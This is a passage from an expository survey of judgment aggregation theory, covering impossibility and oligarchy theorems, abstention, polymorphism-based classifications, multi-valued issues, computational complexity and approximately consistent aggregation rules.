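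The same exception explains why a version of Arrow's theorem can fail for preferences that need not be transitive. Gil Kalai considered groups whose members say which alternative in each pair is better, and whose preferences may form cycles. He expected a version of Arrow's theorem to hold for four or more alternatives whenever the rules permit some but not all of the possible patterns and don't depend on the names of the alternatives. Eyal Beigman showed that this is true for monotonic rules but not in general. In Dokow and Holzman's terms, all these agendas are totally blocked, but some are affine. With five alternatives, for example, the permitted patterns can be exactly those in which every alternative beats an even number of others, a condition that the parity rule preserves. No affine case exists when the number of alternatives leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, so Kalai was right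 about six or ten alternatives.

When monotonicity is not required, a unanimous and independent rule that treats all questions alike, and yes and no alike, can be non-dictatorial if and only if the agenda is affine or has the median property.

### Agendas that follow from their atomic propositions

Many agendas are truth-functional, meaning they consist of atomic propositions and compounds whose answers follow from the answers to the atomic propositions. The contract agenda with a fixed law behaves like one of these, with "liable" as the compound "valid and breach". Dokow and Holzman note that one can check total blockedness and the affine condition for such agendas directly from the propositions.

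With two premises and one conclusion, no truth-functional agenda forces a dictatorship. If the conclusion depends on only one premise, majority voting in an odd group is consistent. If the conclusion has the form "both" or "at least one", with or without negations, an oligarchy is consistent. The only other possibilities are "if and only if" and its negation, for which the parity rule is consistent.

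An agenda with three premises can force a dictatorship. Suppose an applicant qualifies for a benefit if at least two of three criteria hold. If the applicant doesn't qualify, meeting the first criterion implies failing the second. If the applicant does qualify, failing the second implies meeting the third. Alternating these steps leads from every criterion to its negation and back, and the conclusion is linked to the criteria in both directions. The agenda is also even-number negatable, so only a dictatorship is unanimous and independent. If the benefit required all three criteria, the intersection rule would also be unanimous and independent.

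Mongin reports a theorem that Nehring and Puppe published in 2008. Suppose a truth-functional agenda contains at least one compound proposition that is neither settled by logic nor equivalent to an atomic proposition or its negation. Then under every independent and monotonic rule that can return every judgment set, there is a person, not necessarily a dictator, who can keep the group from accepting some proposition. The person and the proposition may differ from rule to rule, but an anonymous rule must give everybody the same veto.

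For some of these agendas, Nehring and Puppe also show that all the independent and monotonic rules are *oligarchies with default*. Under such a rule, the group adopts the answer of a fixed set of oligarchs when they agree on a proposition, and a default answer when they disagree. On the contract agenda, the default is "no" to every question.

### Which logics the theorem covers

Early theorems, including List and Pettit's, used propositional logic, which builds compounds from words such as "and", "or" and "not". This leaves out statements about all members of a class, about what is necessary or obligatory, and about what would happen if something else did. Dietrich therefore asked what the proofs really need from a logic, and arrived at a short list of conditions. In the version that List and colleagues give, they are these:

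- a proposition and its negation are inconsistent together;
- every part of a consistent set is consistent;
- the empty set is consistent, and one can extend every consistent set to a consistent set that contains one of each proposition and its negation.

The proof above needs only the fact that a set implies a proposition exactly when it is inconsistent with that proposition's negation. Its profiles use consistent subsets of a minimally inconsistent set, each of which extends to a complete judgment set by the third condition. Mongin's version adds compactness (every inconsistent set has a finite inconsistent subset), which matters only if the set of propositions is infinite.

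The general approach also lets one fix the law precisely, by leaving it off the agenda and counting any set of judgments that conflicts with it as inconsistent. Dietrich and List treat rankings the same way. Their language contains statements of the form "x is better than y", and they build the properties of strict rankings, such as transitivity, into the logic. This makes Arrow's theorem for strict rankings a special case of the theorem about judgments.

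Dietrich's conditions exclude some kinds of reasoning. They require that additional premises never cancel a conclusion. Someone who has seen only black ravens may infer that all ravens are black, but seeing a white raven would cancel that inference. The conditions also exclude logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Mongin notes that most logics of common knowledge are not compact.

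The impossibility may or may not hold in a logic outside the list. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) cites work by Porello on non-classical logics in which majority voting stays consistent, and work by Wen on logics with cancellable inferences, in which the impossibility persists.

### One proposition and repeated "necessarily"

Modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", meets Dietrich's conditions, so an agenda may contain modal statements alongside ordinary ones. Nagai and Ono asked whether the impossibility still holds if every proposition on the agenda is modal and built from a single statement p.

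In modal logic, p is necessary at a point if it holds at every point reachable from it in one step. Suppose a machine cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its first step takes it to state 0 or 1, but nobody knows which. A warning light is on in some of the states, and the observers disagree about which. They vote on whether the light is certain to be on after one step, after two steps, and so on. If p is "the light is on", these propositions are "necessarily p", "necessarily necessarily p", and so on.

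| The light is certain to be on after | if it is on in states |
|---|---|
| one step | 0 and 1 |
| two steps | 1 and 2 |
| three steps | 2 and 3 |
| four steps | 3 and 0 |

The list starts again at five steps, so there are only four different questions. If the light is certain to be on after one step and after three, it is on in all four states, so it is also certain to be on after two. Yes to one step, yes to three steps and no to two steps therefore form a minimally inconsistent set. Majority voting produces these answers when one observer thinks that the light is on in every state, another only in 0 and 1, and a third only in 2 and 3.

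Nagai and Ono consider cycles of any length r in which each step moves the machine k places forward. The possible starting states include 0 and k, and any others lie between them. Each proposition has a group of states, and a set of judgments is then consistent exactly when the groups of the accepted propositions do not together cover the group of any rejected one. If r and k have no common factor and k is less than r/3, the propositions conditionally entail one another all the way around the cycle, and the only rules that satisfy the paper's axioms are dictatorships. The machine is the case r = 4 and k = 1.

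Nagai and Ono prove the same for another agenda, whose propositions alternate "necessarily" and "possibly". From each state w, one can move to w + a for every a in a fixed set of numbers, which must contain k − a whenever it contains a. At w, "necessarily possibly necessarily p" then reduces to "necessarily p" judged from w + k, so the new propositions again correspond to overlapping groups of states.

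The axioms are unanimity and "positive-negative neutrality", which Nehring and Puppe call being unbiased. If the same people support a proposition in one profile and its negation in another, the group must accept the proposition in the first profile exactly when it accepts the negation in the second. This condition is stronger than independence, and the result needs the stronger condition. The paper overstates its theorems when it describes them as showing that independent aggregation fails. Apart from pairs of a proposition and its negation, every minimally inconsistent set on these agendas contains exactly one "no", and the rest are "yes". Therefore no conditional entailment leads from a "no" to a "yes", and the agendas are not totally blocked.

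The intersection rule is consistent on all of them. Under this rule, the observers conclude that the light is certain to be on after two steps only if every one of them thinks so. The outcome matches the judgment of a single observer who believes that the light is on in exactly those states where everyone believes it is on. The rule is unanimous, anonymous, independent and monotonic, and fails only the requirement to treat "yes" and "no" alike. Nagai and Ono's theorem therefore belongs with the earlier results on unbiased rules, and shows how few and simple the propositions can be.

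## Oligarchies when the group may leave questions open

The dictatorship theorems assume completeness, meaning that the group must answer every question on its agenda. An expert panel that splits four to three might prefer to leave the question open, and a group allowed to do this might hope to avoid a dictator. In *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences*, Gärdenfors (2006) argued that groups should have this freedom, calling completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption" and blaming it for the impossibility results. If nobody has an opinion on a proposition, the group has no reason to accept either the proposition or its negation.

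### Completeness, closure and consistency

Deductive closure, the requirement to accept whatever follows from one's judgments, comes automatically with completeness and consistency. Without completeness, it becomes a separate requirement.

In the example of the court with a fixed law, let ? mark a question that the court leaves open, and let the order of the questions be valid, breach, liable. Of the 27 strings of 1, 0 and ?, ten are consistent and closed: the feasible strings 000, 100, 010 and 111, and the incomplete strings 1??, ?1?, 0?0, ?00, ??0 and ???. The string ??0 means that the defendant is not liable, but it is left open which premise fails. The string 11? is consistent but not closed, because liability follows from the two premises.

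Each of the ten strings records what one or more feasible strings have in common. For example, 1?? is what 100 and 111 share. A rule under which the group accepts exactly what all members of a fixed coalition accept therefore always gives consistent and closed judgments. Such a rule is an oligarchy, and the theorems below show when no other independent rule guarantees such judgments.

### Gärdenfors's theorem

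In Gärdenfors's model, individuals may abstain too, but their judgments and the group's must be consistent and closed. Someone who does not accept p may reject it or have no opinion, so the model weakens independence to let the decision on p depend on both who accepts p and who accepts "not p". The rule must also be unanimous.

The agenda must contain the negations, conjunctions and disjunctions of all its propositions. For every proposition that logic alone does not settle, it must also contain another that is logically independent of it. Only an infinite agenda can meet both conditions.

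A coalition is decisive if the group accepts whatever all its members accept, regardless of what the others think. Gärdenfors proves that the decisive coalitions form a filter. The whole group is decisive by unanimity, and adding members to a decisive coalition leaves it decisive. The remaining step is to show that the overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive.

Suppose that A and B are decisive and that everyone who belongs to both accepts "the contract was valid". Suppose also that the members of A outside B believe an unrelated proposition, such as "it rained that day", and the members of B outside A believe its negation. Everyone in A then accepts "the contract was valid or it rained", and everyone in B accepts "the contract was valid or it did not rain". The group accepts both, and together they imply that the contract was valid, so the group accepts that too. By independence,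 it would still do so if the members had other opinions about the rain, so the overlap of A and B is decisive.

In a finite group there is therefore a smallest decisive coalition. If the rule is also anonymous, this coalition is the whole group.

The proof requires the court to vote on "the contract was valid or it rained", which no court would do. Gärdenfors defends the infinite agenda as an idealization of a society's freedom to introduce new arguments. The conclusion is only that the group accepts a proposition if all the oligarchs accept it. This leaves open whether the group can also accept one on which they disagree.

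### Where the dictator's proof breaks off

Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, remove both limitations. They first assume that individuals have complete and consistent judgments, and require only closure from the group. If the agenda is totally blocked and even-number negatable, the independent rules that adopt any judgment set everyone submits are exactly the oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition if and only if all the oligarchs do.

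The versions of the dictatorship theorem that assume monotonicity, systematicity or both also hold here, with oligarchies in place of dictatorships. The agenda conditions are again necessary for groups of three or more. Consistency does not have to be assumed, because the judgments that consistent people share are always consistent.

As List points out, most of the proof of the dictatorship theorem survives without completeness:

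- **Conditional entailment.** If C wins for p, and p conditionally entails q, the same profile as before makes the group accept p and the other premises. Closure then requires it to accept q, so C wins for q. On a totally blocked agenda, all propositions therefore have the same winning coalitions.
- **Larger coalitions.** The earlier proof assumed that if a coalition D loses, the people outside D win, which depends on completeness. Closure gives a direct argument. In the same profile, the group accepts p and everything else in the minimally inconsistent set except q. These propositions imply "not q", which exactly the members of D accept, so D wins.
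- **Overlaps.** The group accepts everything in the set except p, which implies "not p". Exactly the members of both C and D accept "not p", so their overlap wins.

The empty coalition cannot win, because if it did, the group would accept propositions that nobody accepts, even when everyone submits the same judgment set. The winning coalitions therefore form a filter, and a finite group has a smallest winning coalition M.

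The earlier proof used completeness at this step to show that, for any coalition, either it or its complement is winning. This made the filter an ultrafilter and reduced M to one person. Without completeness, M can have several members. If i is one of them, neither i alone nor everyone except i is a winning coalition, since neither includes all of M. So when i accepts p and everyone else accepts "not p", the group leaves the question open. Restoring the completeness requirement rules this out and leaves only dictators.

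On an affine agenda, the argument about larger coalitions fails, and stranger rules are possible. Dietrich and List construct one for a group of three in which the only winning coalitions are person 3 alone and the whole group. Suppose the three witnesses use it to decide whether Ann was at the party, whether Bob was, and whether both or neither were. The group adopts Witness 3's answer to a question whenever Witnesses 1 and 2 agree with each other, even if they both disagree with Witness 3, and otherwise leaves the question open. For the strings 100, 010 and 111, it accepts "both or neither" and leaves the other two questions open. The result is always closed, because it consists of the answers that Witness 3's string shares with the result of the parity rule. But if Witness 1 comes to accept "both or neither" too, the group no longer accepts it.

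### Members who abstain

Dietrich and List then let individuals abstain as well, as long as their judgments are consistent and closed. The agenda conditions stay the same, Gärdenfors's weaker form of independence is enough, and again only oligarchies remain.

This excludes a procedure that many committees use, asking whether anyone objects. Under this rule, a group accepts a proposition if at least one member accepts it and no member accepts its negation. The rule is anonymous and satisfies the weaker independence. But suppose one judge believes only that the contract was valid, and a colleague believes only that there was a breach. Nobody objects to either finding, so the court accepts both premises but not "liable", which neither judge accepts. The proof shows more generally that a coalition that wins when everyone else abstains must also win when everyone else objects. An oligarch who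 abstains therefore blocks a proposition just as one who rejects it does.

The example of the same two judges also rules out following a chair and turning to a deputy wherever the chair has no opinion. For rankings, letting a second person break the first person's ties satisfies Arrow's conditions because indifference in a weak order is transitive. Gaps in someone's opinions need not be transitive.

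Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, reached closely related results independently, and both pairs of researchers presented their work at a workshop at Yale in September 2006. Dokow and Holzman extend their model of feasible strings by allowing abstentions on some issues, and show that the conditions on the feasible set that force a dictatorship without abstentions lead to an oligarchy with them. Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's oligarchy theorem both follow. In both Gibbard's theorem and Dokow and Holzman's model, the group ranks x strictly above y only when every oligarch does. When the oligarchs disagree, the group is indifferent in Gibbard's theorem but can leave the comparison open in Dokow and Holzman's model.

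Christoff and Grossi (2016), in *Liquid Democracy*, state the theorem for the case where both individuals and the group may abstain but must be consistent and closed. They also show that majority voting still gives consistent and closed results on agendas with the median property, if the group accepts a proposition when more people accept it than reject it. Suppose p and q are incompatible and the group accepts p. Everyone who accepts p rejects q, and everyone who accepts q rejects p. Since p has more supporters than opponents, q must have more opponents than supporters, so the group rejects q.

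### What an anonymous court leaves undecided

An oligarchy is anonymous only if it includes everyone. If i is an oligarch and j is not, the group accepts a proposition that only j rejects, but not one that only i rejects, so swapping their judgments changes the outcome. On the agendas covered by the theorem, the only anonymous rule therefore accepts exactly the propositions that everyone accepts.

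The contract agenda is one of them if the judges also vote on the law. In the original case, all three judges accept the law, and each pair agrees on one other proposition.

| Oligarchs | The court accepts | The court leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | law, not liable | valid, breach |
| Judges 1 and 3 | law, valid | breach, liable |
| Judges 2 and 3 | law, breach | valid, liable |
| All three judges | law | valid, breach, liable |

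The anonymous court can only confirm the law, and it leaves the contract, the defendant's conduct and liability undecided. Larger groups will usually agree on even less. For example, if each of twenty people independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposition, the chance that they all accept it is about 36 percent.

With a fixed law, the agenda is not totally blocked, and only the theorem for systematic rules applies. Abstention then gives the court something useful. Suppose that every "yes" requires all the judges, while a "no" requires at least m of them, with the same m for each question. If m is 1, this is the intersection rule, and if m is the size of the court, it is the rule of accepting only what everyone accepts. Every value in between also gives consistent and closed judgments:

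- If the court accepts both premises, every judge does, so every judge accepts "liable".
- If m judges reject a premise, they also reject liability.
- If everyone accepts "valid" and m judges reject liability, those m judges must reject "breach". The same holds with the premises exchanged.

With m = 2, the court in the original case finds the defendant not liable and leaves both premises open. The majority supports this verdict, but the court gives no reason for it. The rule is anonymous and independent, but it favours "no", so it isn't systematic.

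Once the law is on the agenda, the rule fails. Suppose two judges reject the law and accept both premises but not liability, while the third accepts the law and rejects everything else. The court rejects the law with two votes and liability with three. Together, these rejections imply that the contract was valid and that there was a breach, but the court accepts neither premise because each has only two of the three votes it needs.

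### Giving up closure as well

If the group's judgments only have to be consistent, supermajority rules can be used again. They are anonymous, systematic and monotonic, and the threshold depends on the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. For seven judges and a fixed law, five votes are enough. If the judges also vote on the law, the largest such set has four members ("valid", "breach", "law" and "not liable"), and the threshold rises to six.

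Suppose five of the seven judges accept everything, one rejects only "valid" and "liable", and one rejects only "breach" and "liable". The court accepts the law unanimously and each premise by six votes to one, but "liable" has only five votes. As with the fixed law, the court is consistent but does not accept liability, although its findings imply it. Adding the missing conclusion would violate independence, because if the other two judges had instead rejected both premises, "liable" would have the same five supporters but would no longer follow from the court's findings.

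Supermajority rules also treat acceptance and non-acceptance differently, since six judges must agree to accept a proposition but two can block it. List reports a theorem by Dietrich and List suggesting that this asymmetry is unavoidable. Even if individuals and the group need only be consistent, a rule must have different criteria for accepting and rejecting propositions to avoid a dictatorship.

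### Whether a group has to decide

List objects to abstention because an agenda usually contains the questions that a group needs to settle, perhaps even by definition. The objection is persuasive for a court verdict, because if the court reaches no finding on liability, someone still has to decide whether the defendant pays.

A default answer does not solve the problem on a totally blocked agenda. Suppose two judges vote on two premises, then on liability, then on the law, and the court reads every open question as a "no". If one judge submits 1100 and the other 0001, they agree only that the defendant is not liable, and the default turns the result into 0000. This is inconsistent, because if the defendant is not liable, the law can be false only if both premises hold. The default makes the group's judgments complete, so the dictatorship theorem applies again.

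But not every question needs an immediate answer. A scientific panel can report that its members disagree, and a court need not settle both premises if one is enough to decide the case. Completeness is therefore too strong as a general requirement, as Gärdenfors argued. His theorem shows, however, that dropping it gains little if closure and independence remain. Instead of one person who decides everything, the group has one or more people who can each prevent a decision.

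Gärdenfors accepts that unanimity is the only democratic option under these conditions, and considers whether deliberation could make it workable. Discussion may change people's opinions before they vote, and the political theorist Jon Elster suggested that rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences. John Dryzek and List are more cautious and see such theorems as showing what deliberation has to achieve.

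List suggests that supermajority rules might suit bodies that already work by consensus, and names the UN Security Council and the EU's Council of Ministers. Such rules risk stalemate, because a small minority can block any judgment. That risk seems reasonable where the status quo is tolerable, but not where delay does harm. Dietrich and List suggest that giving up independence may be better than giving up closure.

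## Issues with more than two positions, and rules that nearly satisfy the axioms

The theorems so far concern yes-or-no questions and rules that satisfy the axioms on every profile. But a club filling an office chooses among several candidates, and a court might accept a rule that gives contradictory judgments in one case in a million. Most of the work on both problems relies on a link between judgment aggregation and universal algebra, the general study of operations on sets.

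### Independent rules as polymorphisms

The votes form a table with one row for each person and one column for each question, and every row is a feasible string. Under independence, the group's answer to a question depends only on that question's column. An independent rule is therefore a list of functions, one for each column, and it is consistent if the functions always turn a table of feasible rows into a feasible row. Algebraists call such a list a *polymorphism* of the feasible set. Three rules from earlier sections are standard examples of polymorphisms.

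- The majority of three votes preserves every set defined by conditions on pairs of questions, such as the strings 00, 01 and 11 for the stadium and the car park.
- Conjunction, the intersection rule for two people, preserves the contract case. Two judges who submit (a, b, a and b) and (c, d, c and d) produce the answers "a and c", "b and d" and "a and b and c and d". The last answer is the conjunction of the other two, as the law requires.
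- Addition modulo 2 of three people's answers, the parity rule for three, preserves affine sets.

Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, made the connection explicit. This let the field use results that computer scientists had developed to determine which constraint problems computers can solve quickly. One is Schaefer's theorem about yes-or-no questions. If a rule must be unanimous and apply the same function to every question, then for any collection of constraints, either one of four operations preserves them all (conjunction, disjunction, the majority of three, or the sum of three modulo 2), or only dictatorships do.

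Schaefer's theorem does not cover rules that treat questions differently. On a totally blocked agenda, however, unanimity and independence force the same function on every question, so the theorem applies, and one can go through the four operations:

- If conjunction preserves the feasible set, no minimally inconsistent set contains two "no" answers. Then no conditional entailment leads from a "no" to a "yes", and the agenda is not totally blocked. The argument for disjunction is the same with yes and no exchanged.
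- If the majority of three preserves the feasible set, every minimally inconsistent set has two members, which cannot happen on a totally blocked agenda.
- Only the sum modulo 2 remains, and it preserves exactly the affine sets.

This gives a new proof of Dokow and Holzman's characterization of the yes-or-no agendas that force a dictatorship. Szegedy and Xu also show that when the agenda is not totally blocked, each question falls into one of two cases. Either every unanimous and independent rule lets one person decide the question, or some such rule decides it by one of the four operations. In the club that ranks three candidates and votes on its fee, the comparisons between candidates fall into the first case and the fee into the second.

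### Proofs by derived constraints

The algebraic approach also provides a method of proof. Fixing the answers to some questions in a constraint and ignoring some of the others produces a new constraint. Every unanimous and independent rule that preserves the original constraint also preserves the new one. Szegedy and Xu call this construction a gadget.

For rankings of three alternatives, let the questions be "x above y?", "y above z?" and "z above x?". Every string of answers is feasible except 000 and 111. Suppose each voter gives opposite answers to the first and last questions. If everyone says no to the middle question, the group does too, so it cannot say no to both of the others. If everyone says yes to it, the group cannot say yes to both. By independence, the group's answers to the first and last questions do not depend on the answers to the middle one, so they must be opposite.

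The same holds for any two of the three questions. Suppose each person gives the same answer to "x above y?" and "z above x?", and the opposite answer to "y above z?". The group's answer to "y above z?" is then the opposite of its answers to the other two, so those two answers are the same. All three questions therefore have the same winning coalitions. This is the neutrality step in Arrow's theorem. Szegedy and Xu finish the proof with the known fact that a unanimous function applied to all three questions always gives consistent answers only if it is a dictatorship.

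A 1968 theorem by Geiger guarantees that the gadget method always works for rules that apply the same function to every question. Szegedy and Xu extend this to rules with a different function for each question, and bound the number of extra questions a gadget needs. So whenever a feasible set allows only dictatorships, a finite collection of gadgets proves it.

### Several positions on one issue

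Suppose a club elects a president and a treasurer from three candidates, and nobody may hold both offices.

| | President | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ann | Bob |
| Member 2 | Bob | Ann |
| Member 3 | Cem | Ann |

Ann has a majority for treasurer, but the vote for president is split three ways. If the club breaks such ties by following Member 1, Ann gets both offices. Other ways of breaking ties fail on other profiles. Dokow and Holzman proved that only dictatorships work here if the group decides each office separately and may choose only someone a member has proposed for it.

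They called this last condition *supportiveness*, meaning that on every issue the group adopts a position that somebody in it holds. For yes-or-no questions it is the same as unanimity on each issue. With more positions it is stronger, because a unanimous rule may choose a position that nobody holds. For example, suppose three people each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three issues, and each person's answers must add up to a multiple of 3. The group can decide each issue by taking the first person's answer, subtracting the second's, adding the third's and keeping the remainder on division by 3. This rule is unanimous and independent, and the group's answers also add up to a multiple of 3. But it is not supportive, because if the first and third people answer 0 on an issue and the second answers 1, the group's answer is 2.

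*Aggregation of non-binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) extends total blockedness to issues with more than two positions. If we keep only two positions on each issue, the feasible strings that use those positions form a yes-or-no agenda with its own conditional entailments. Each entailment links a choice on one issue, such as "Ann rather than Bob for president", to a choice on another. A feasible set is totally blocked if the entailments from all these smaller agendas together connect every such choice to every other.

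If a set is not totally blocked, some supportive and independent rule has no dictator. Only dictatorships are supportive and independent when the set is totally blocked, some issue has more than two positions, and conditions on pairs of issues are not enough to define the set. The example with multiples of 3 meets these conditions, so any independent rule for it that is not a dictatorship sometimes chooses a position nobody holds. Affine sets are no longer an exception once some issue has a third position. For totally blocked sets that conditions on pairs do define, such as the club's, Dokow and Holzman had a complete answer only when there are three positions.

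Szegedy and Xu completed the classification with a test rather than a condition on the set. Their result covers totally blocked sets with at least one issue that has more than two positions. If some group has a supportive and independent rule without a dictator, then a group of at most three has one, so it is enough to check groups up to that size. If supportiveness is weakened to unanimity, the limit on group size is the number of positions.

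The argument for supportive rules starts with the smallest group that has a non-dictatorial rule, assumed to have at least four voters, and a question on which everybody chooses between the same two positions, u and v. If two voters always vote alike, the rule acts as a rule for a smaller group, which must have a dictator. The merged pair cannot be the dictator in every case. Otherwise, when voters 1 and 2 choose u and everyone else chooses v, the group would have to choose u because 1 and 2 agree, and v because 3 and 4 agree. So merging some pair, say 1 and 2, makes someone else the dictator, say voter 4. Then voter 4 also decides whenever 1 and 3 agree, or 2 and 3. With only two positions, two of these three voters always agree, so voter 4 always decides. Total blockedness then extends this from one pair of positions to all of them.

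Unanimous rules need one more step, which shows that they are supportive. In a group with more members than there are positions, at least two members agree on any given issue. Treating these two as one member gives a rule for a smaller group, which again must have a dictator, so the group adopts a position that somebody holds. The previous argument then applies. Szegedy and Xu also used gadgets to show that the club has only dictatorships even if it may choose an officer whom nobody proposed.

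### The cost of finding out

Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of Non-Dictatorial Aggregation*, call a feasible set a *possibility domain* if it has a supportive and independent rule without a dictator. They had already shown that a set has such a rule for two voters exactly when it is not totally blocked. In general, a set is a possibility domain if it has such a rule for two or three voters. A totally blocked affine set, for example, needs three voters, who can use the parity rule.

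There are too many rules for two or three voters to try them all. Three voters can answer a yes-or-no question in eight ways, and unanimity settles two of these, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible functions for each question. Ten questions therefore allow 2⁶⁰ rules, or about a billion billion. Kirousis and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable rule exists and constructs one if it does. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the list of feasible strings. For yes-or-no questions, the problem can be solved with very little memory (it is in the class NLOGSPACE).

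However, the list can be very long even when a short formula describes it. Ten alternatives, for example, have 3,628,800 strict rankings. If the input is a formula or a logical agenda instead of a list, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking whether a formula is true under every assignment. Kirousis and colleagues prove the same bounds for deciding whether an anonymous rule exists. This difficulty matters mainly for groups whose questions and constraints keep changing, since a group with a fixed agenda has to solve the problem only once.

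A possibility domain may still have only unattractive rules, such as one under which different people dictate different choices on the same issue. Kirousis and colleagues therefore also study *uniform* possibility domains, which have a rule that remains non-dictatorial when the votes on each issue are restricted to any two positions. A polynomial-time algorithm recognizes these too. A related family of constraint problems is easy to solve on uniform possibility domains and NP-complete on all other sets.

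### Rules without unanimity

Without unanimity, more rules are possible, even for rankings. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel found all the independent rules that always return a strict ranking of three alternatives. They are dictatorships, rules that reverse one person's ranking, and rules that always answer "yes" to one of the cyclic questions above and "no" to another. Rules of the third kind always put the same alternative first, or always put the same one last, and can rank the other two in any way, for example by majority.

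*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) generalizes this result. A rule counts as trivial if all its answers depend on the same person, or if it is of the "certificate" type, meaning that it fixes the answers to some questions so that every combination of answers to the others is feasible. If every independent rule for two voters is trivial, then so is every independent rule for any larger group. Filmus also verified the main results in the proof checker Lean.

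Filmus then finds all independent rules for yes-or-no sets in which feasibility depends only on the number of yes answers. The table below lists them for three or more questions, leaving out the mirror images obtained by exchanging yes and no. The last column gives the consequence for groups that want an anonymous and unanimous rule.

| Permitted number of yes answers | Independent rules | Anonymous and unanimous? |
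|---|---|---|
| any odd number, or any even number | the parity of a fixed set of voters, reversed on some questions | yes, the parity rule in odd groups |
| at most w | any rule under which w + 1 winning coalitions for different questions always share a member | yes, for example a quota of more than w/(w + 1) of the votes |
| at most w, or all | one oligarchy for all questions, or a fixed "no" to all but w of them | yes, the intersection rule |
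| all or none | any function, the same for all questions | yes, for example majority voting in odd groups |
| anything else | a dictatorship, a reversed dictatorship (only if reversing every answer preserves feasibility) or a certificate | no |

Choosing exactly one of three applicants by a separate vote on each belongs in the last row, and so do rankings of three alternatives.

### Rules sorted by the sets they preserve

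One can also fix the rule and ask which sets it preserves. Polyakov (2026), in *What aggregation rules can be classified as logical concepts?*, considers voters who choose the better alternative from each pair, possibly in cycles. The rules are unanimous, independent and neutral, where neutral here means that renaming the alternatives never matters, so the rules treat "x above y" and "y above x" the same way.

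Polyakov shows that for any finite number of alternatives from five up, each such rule, whatever the size of the group, preserves exactly the same sets as one of four rules for three voters:

- a dictatorship;
- majority voting;
- the parity rule;
- majority voting with one person's vote reversed.

The rules equivalent to a dictatorship or to majority voting are fairly natural, and Polyakov compares the parity rule to a children's counting-out game. The fourth rule is useful if one voter is known to be wrong more often than right. If the other two voters are each right with the same probability, above one half, and this voter is wrong with that probability, no independent and neutral rule is more likely to be correct than the fourth.

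The fourth rule preserves a set exactly when majority voting and the parity rule both preserve it. Studying majority voting and parity is therefore enough to find out which restricted sets of opinions work with a neutral and independent rule. Neither preserves the set of all strict rankings, which implies Arrow's theorem for five or more alternatives.

### Rules that are rarely inconsistent

Majority voting fails fairly often in the contract case. This matters because an impossibility theorem requires only one bad profile, and a group might not mind a failure that is rare enough. Suppose each of three judges independently picks one of the four feasible strings at random. The majority is inconsistent when the judges submit 100, 010 and 111 in some order, which happens in 6 of the 64 profiles, or about 9 percent. In a large court, the majorities on the two premises behave like two independent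 coin tosses, while only about a quarter of the judges accept liability, so the court accepts both premises but rejects liability in about a quarter of cases.

Can an independent rule make contradictions very rare without being close to a rule that avoids them altogether? Two rules are close if they give different results on only a small share of profiles. Kalai, who began this line of work in 2002, studied independent rules for three alternatives when each voter picks a ranking at random. If the group's preferences are rarely cyclic, and each comparison is equally likely to go either way, the rule is close to a dictatorship or a reversed dictatorship. Nathan Keller later showed that for k alternatives and random rankings, an independent rule is within ε of one that is never cyclic if its share of cyclic outcomes is at most a constant times (ε/k²)³. This bound does not depend on the number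 of voters.

*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama 2018, first presented in 2010) extended the question to other agendas. Each voter again chooses independently and with equal probability among the feasible strings. When the conclusion holds exactly when all m premises do, an independent rule for n voters that is inconsistent on a share ε of profiles is within 5m(n²ε)^(1/(m²+m−1)) of an independent rule that is always consistent. In the contract case m is 2, so the distance is at most 10(n²ε)^(1/5).

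The proof uses a trade-off between the two premises. Suppose the court accepts "breach" although Judge 1 rejects it, and Judge 1's vote on "valid" would change the court's finding on validity. Judge 1 rejects liability either way, so changing that vote changes only the court's finding on validity. Since the court accepts "breach", its findings on validity and liability must match to be consistent, but they differ for one of the two votes. If a is the chance that Judge 1's vote on validity is decisive and b is the chance that the court accepts "breach" when Judge 1 rejects it, then ab is at most 4ε.

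It follows that a judge has very little influence on either premise if the court can easily overrule that judge on the other. The remaining judges are few, and they form something close to an oligarchy. But Nehama has to add up the small influences of all the other judges, so the bound depends on n. With contradictions in one case out of a billion, the bound for the contract case reaches 1 at a hundred judges and gives no information beyond that.

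Parity conditions don't have this problem. Suppose m answers must contain an odd number of yeses, and an independent rule violates this on a fraction ε of profiles. If ε is below 1/6, the rule is within mε of a consistent one. In the example of the three witnesses who were asked about Ann and Bob, the bound is 3ε.

Nehama also lets the rule violate independence slightly. The violation for a question is the probability that the group's answer to it changes when we draw a random profile and then redraw everyone's answers to the other questions. If this probability is at most δ for each of m questions, the rule is within 2mδ of a fully independent one. For each way the voters can answer a question, the independent rule gives the answer that the original rule gives most often in that case. Results about independent rules therefore carry over to nearly independent ones on any agenda. If the witnesses'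 rule violates both consistency and independence by at most ε, it is within 27ε of a rule that violates neither.

Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, keep the outcome consistent and relax only independence. A group ranks m alternatives, and each alternative's place is an issue, so independence requires that an alternative's place in the group's ranking depend only on the places that the voters give it. With three or more alternatives, a rule that satisfies this exactly is either constant or always applies the same reshuffling of places to one person's ranking. To measure violations, suppose that the voters' rankings are random and that one voter's ranking is redrawn without moving a given alternative. The measure is the chance that this alternative moves in the group's ranking, summed over all voters and alternatives. If the sum is ε, the rule is within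 a constant times m⁸ε of an exact one. This bound does not include the number of voters, but that number still matters because the sum grows when many voters each cause a few violations.

Falik and Friedgut's proof writes the rule as a vector and the number of violations as a quadratic expression in that vector. The expression is zero exactly when the rule satisfies independence. They use the algebra of permutations to find all the vectors for which the expression is zero, and show that any vector for which it is small must be close to one of these.

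### Bounds that do not depend on the number of voters

*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed the dependence on the number of voters from Nehama's result for the contract case. It assumes that votes on the two premises are random and independent, and that the court uses the same function f for all three questions. For every distance δ there is an ε, the same for courts of all sizes, such that if the court's three answers are inconsistent with probability at most ε, then f is within δ of an oligarchy or a constant. The paper does not give a formula for ε.

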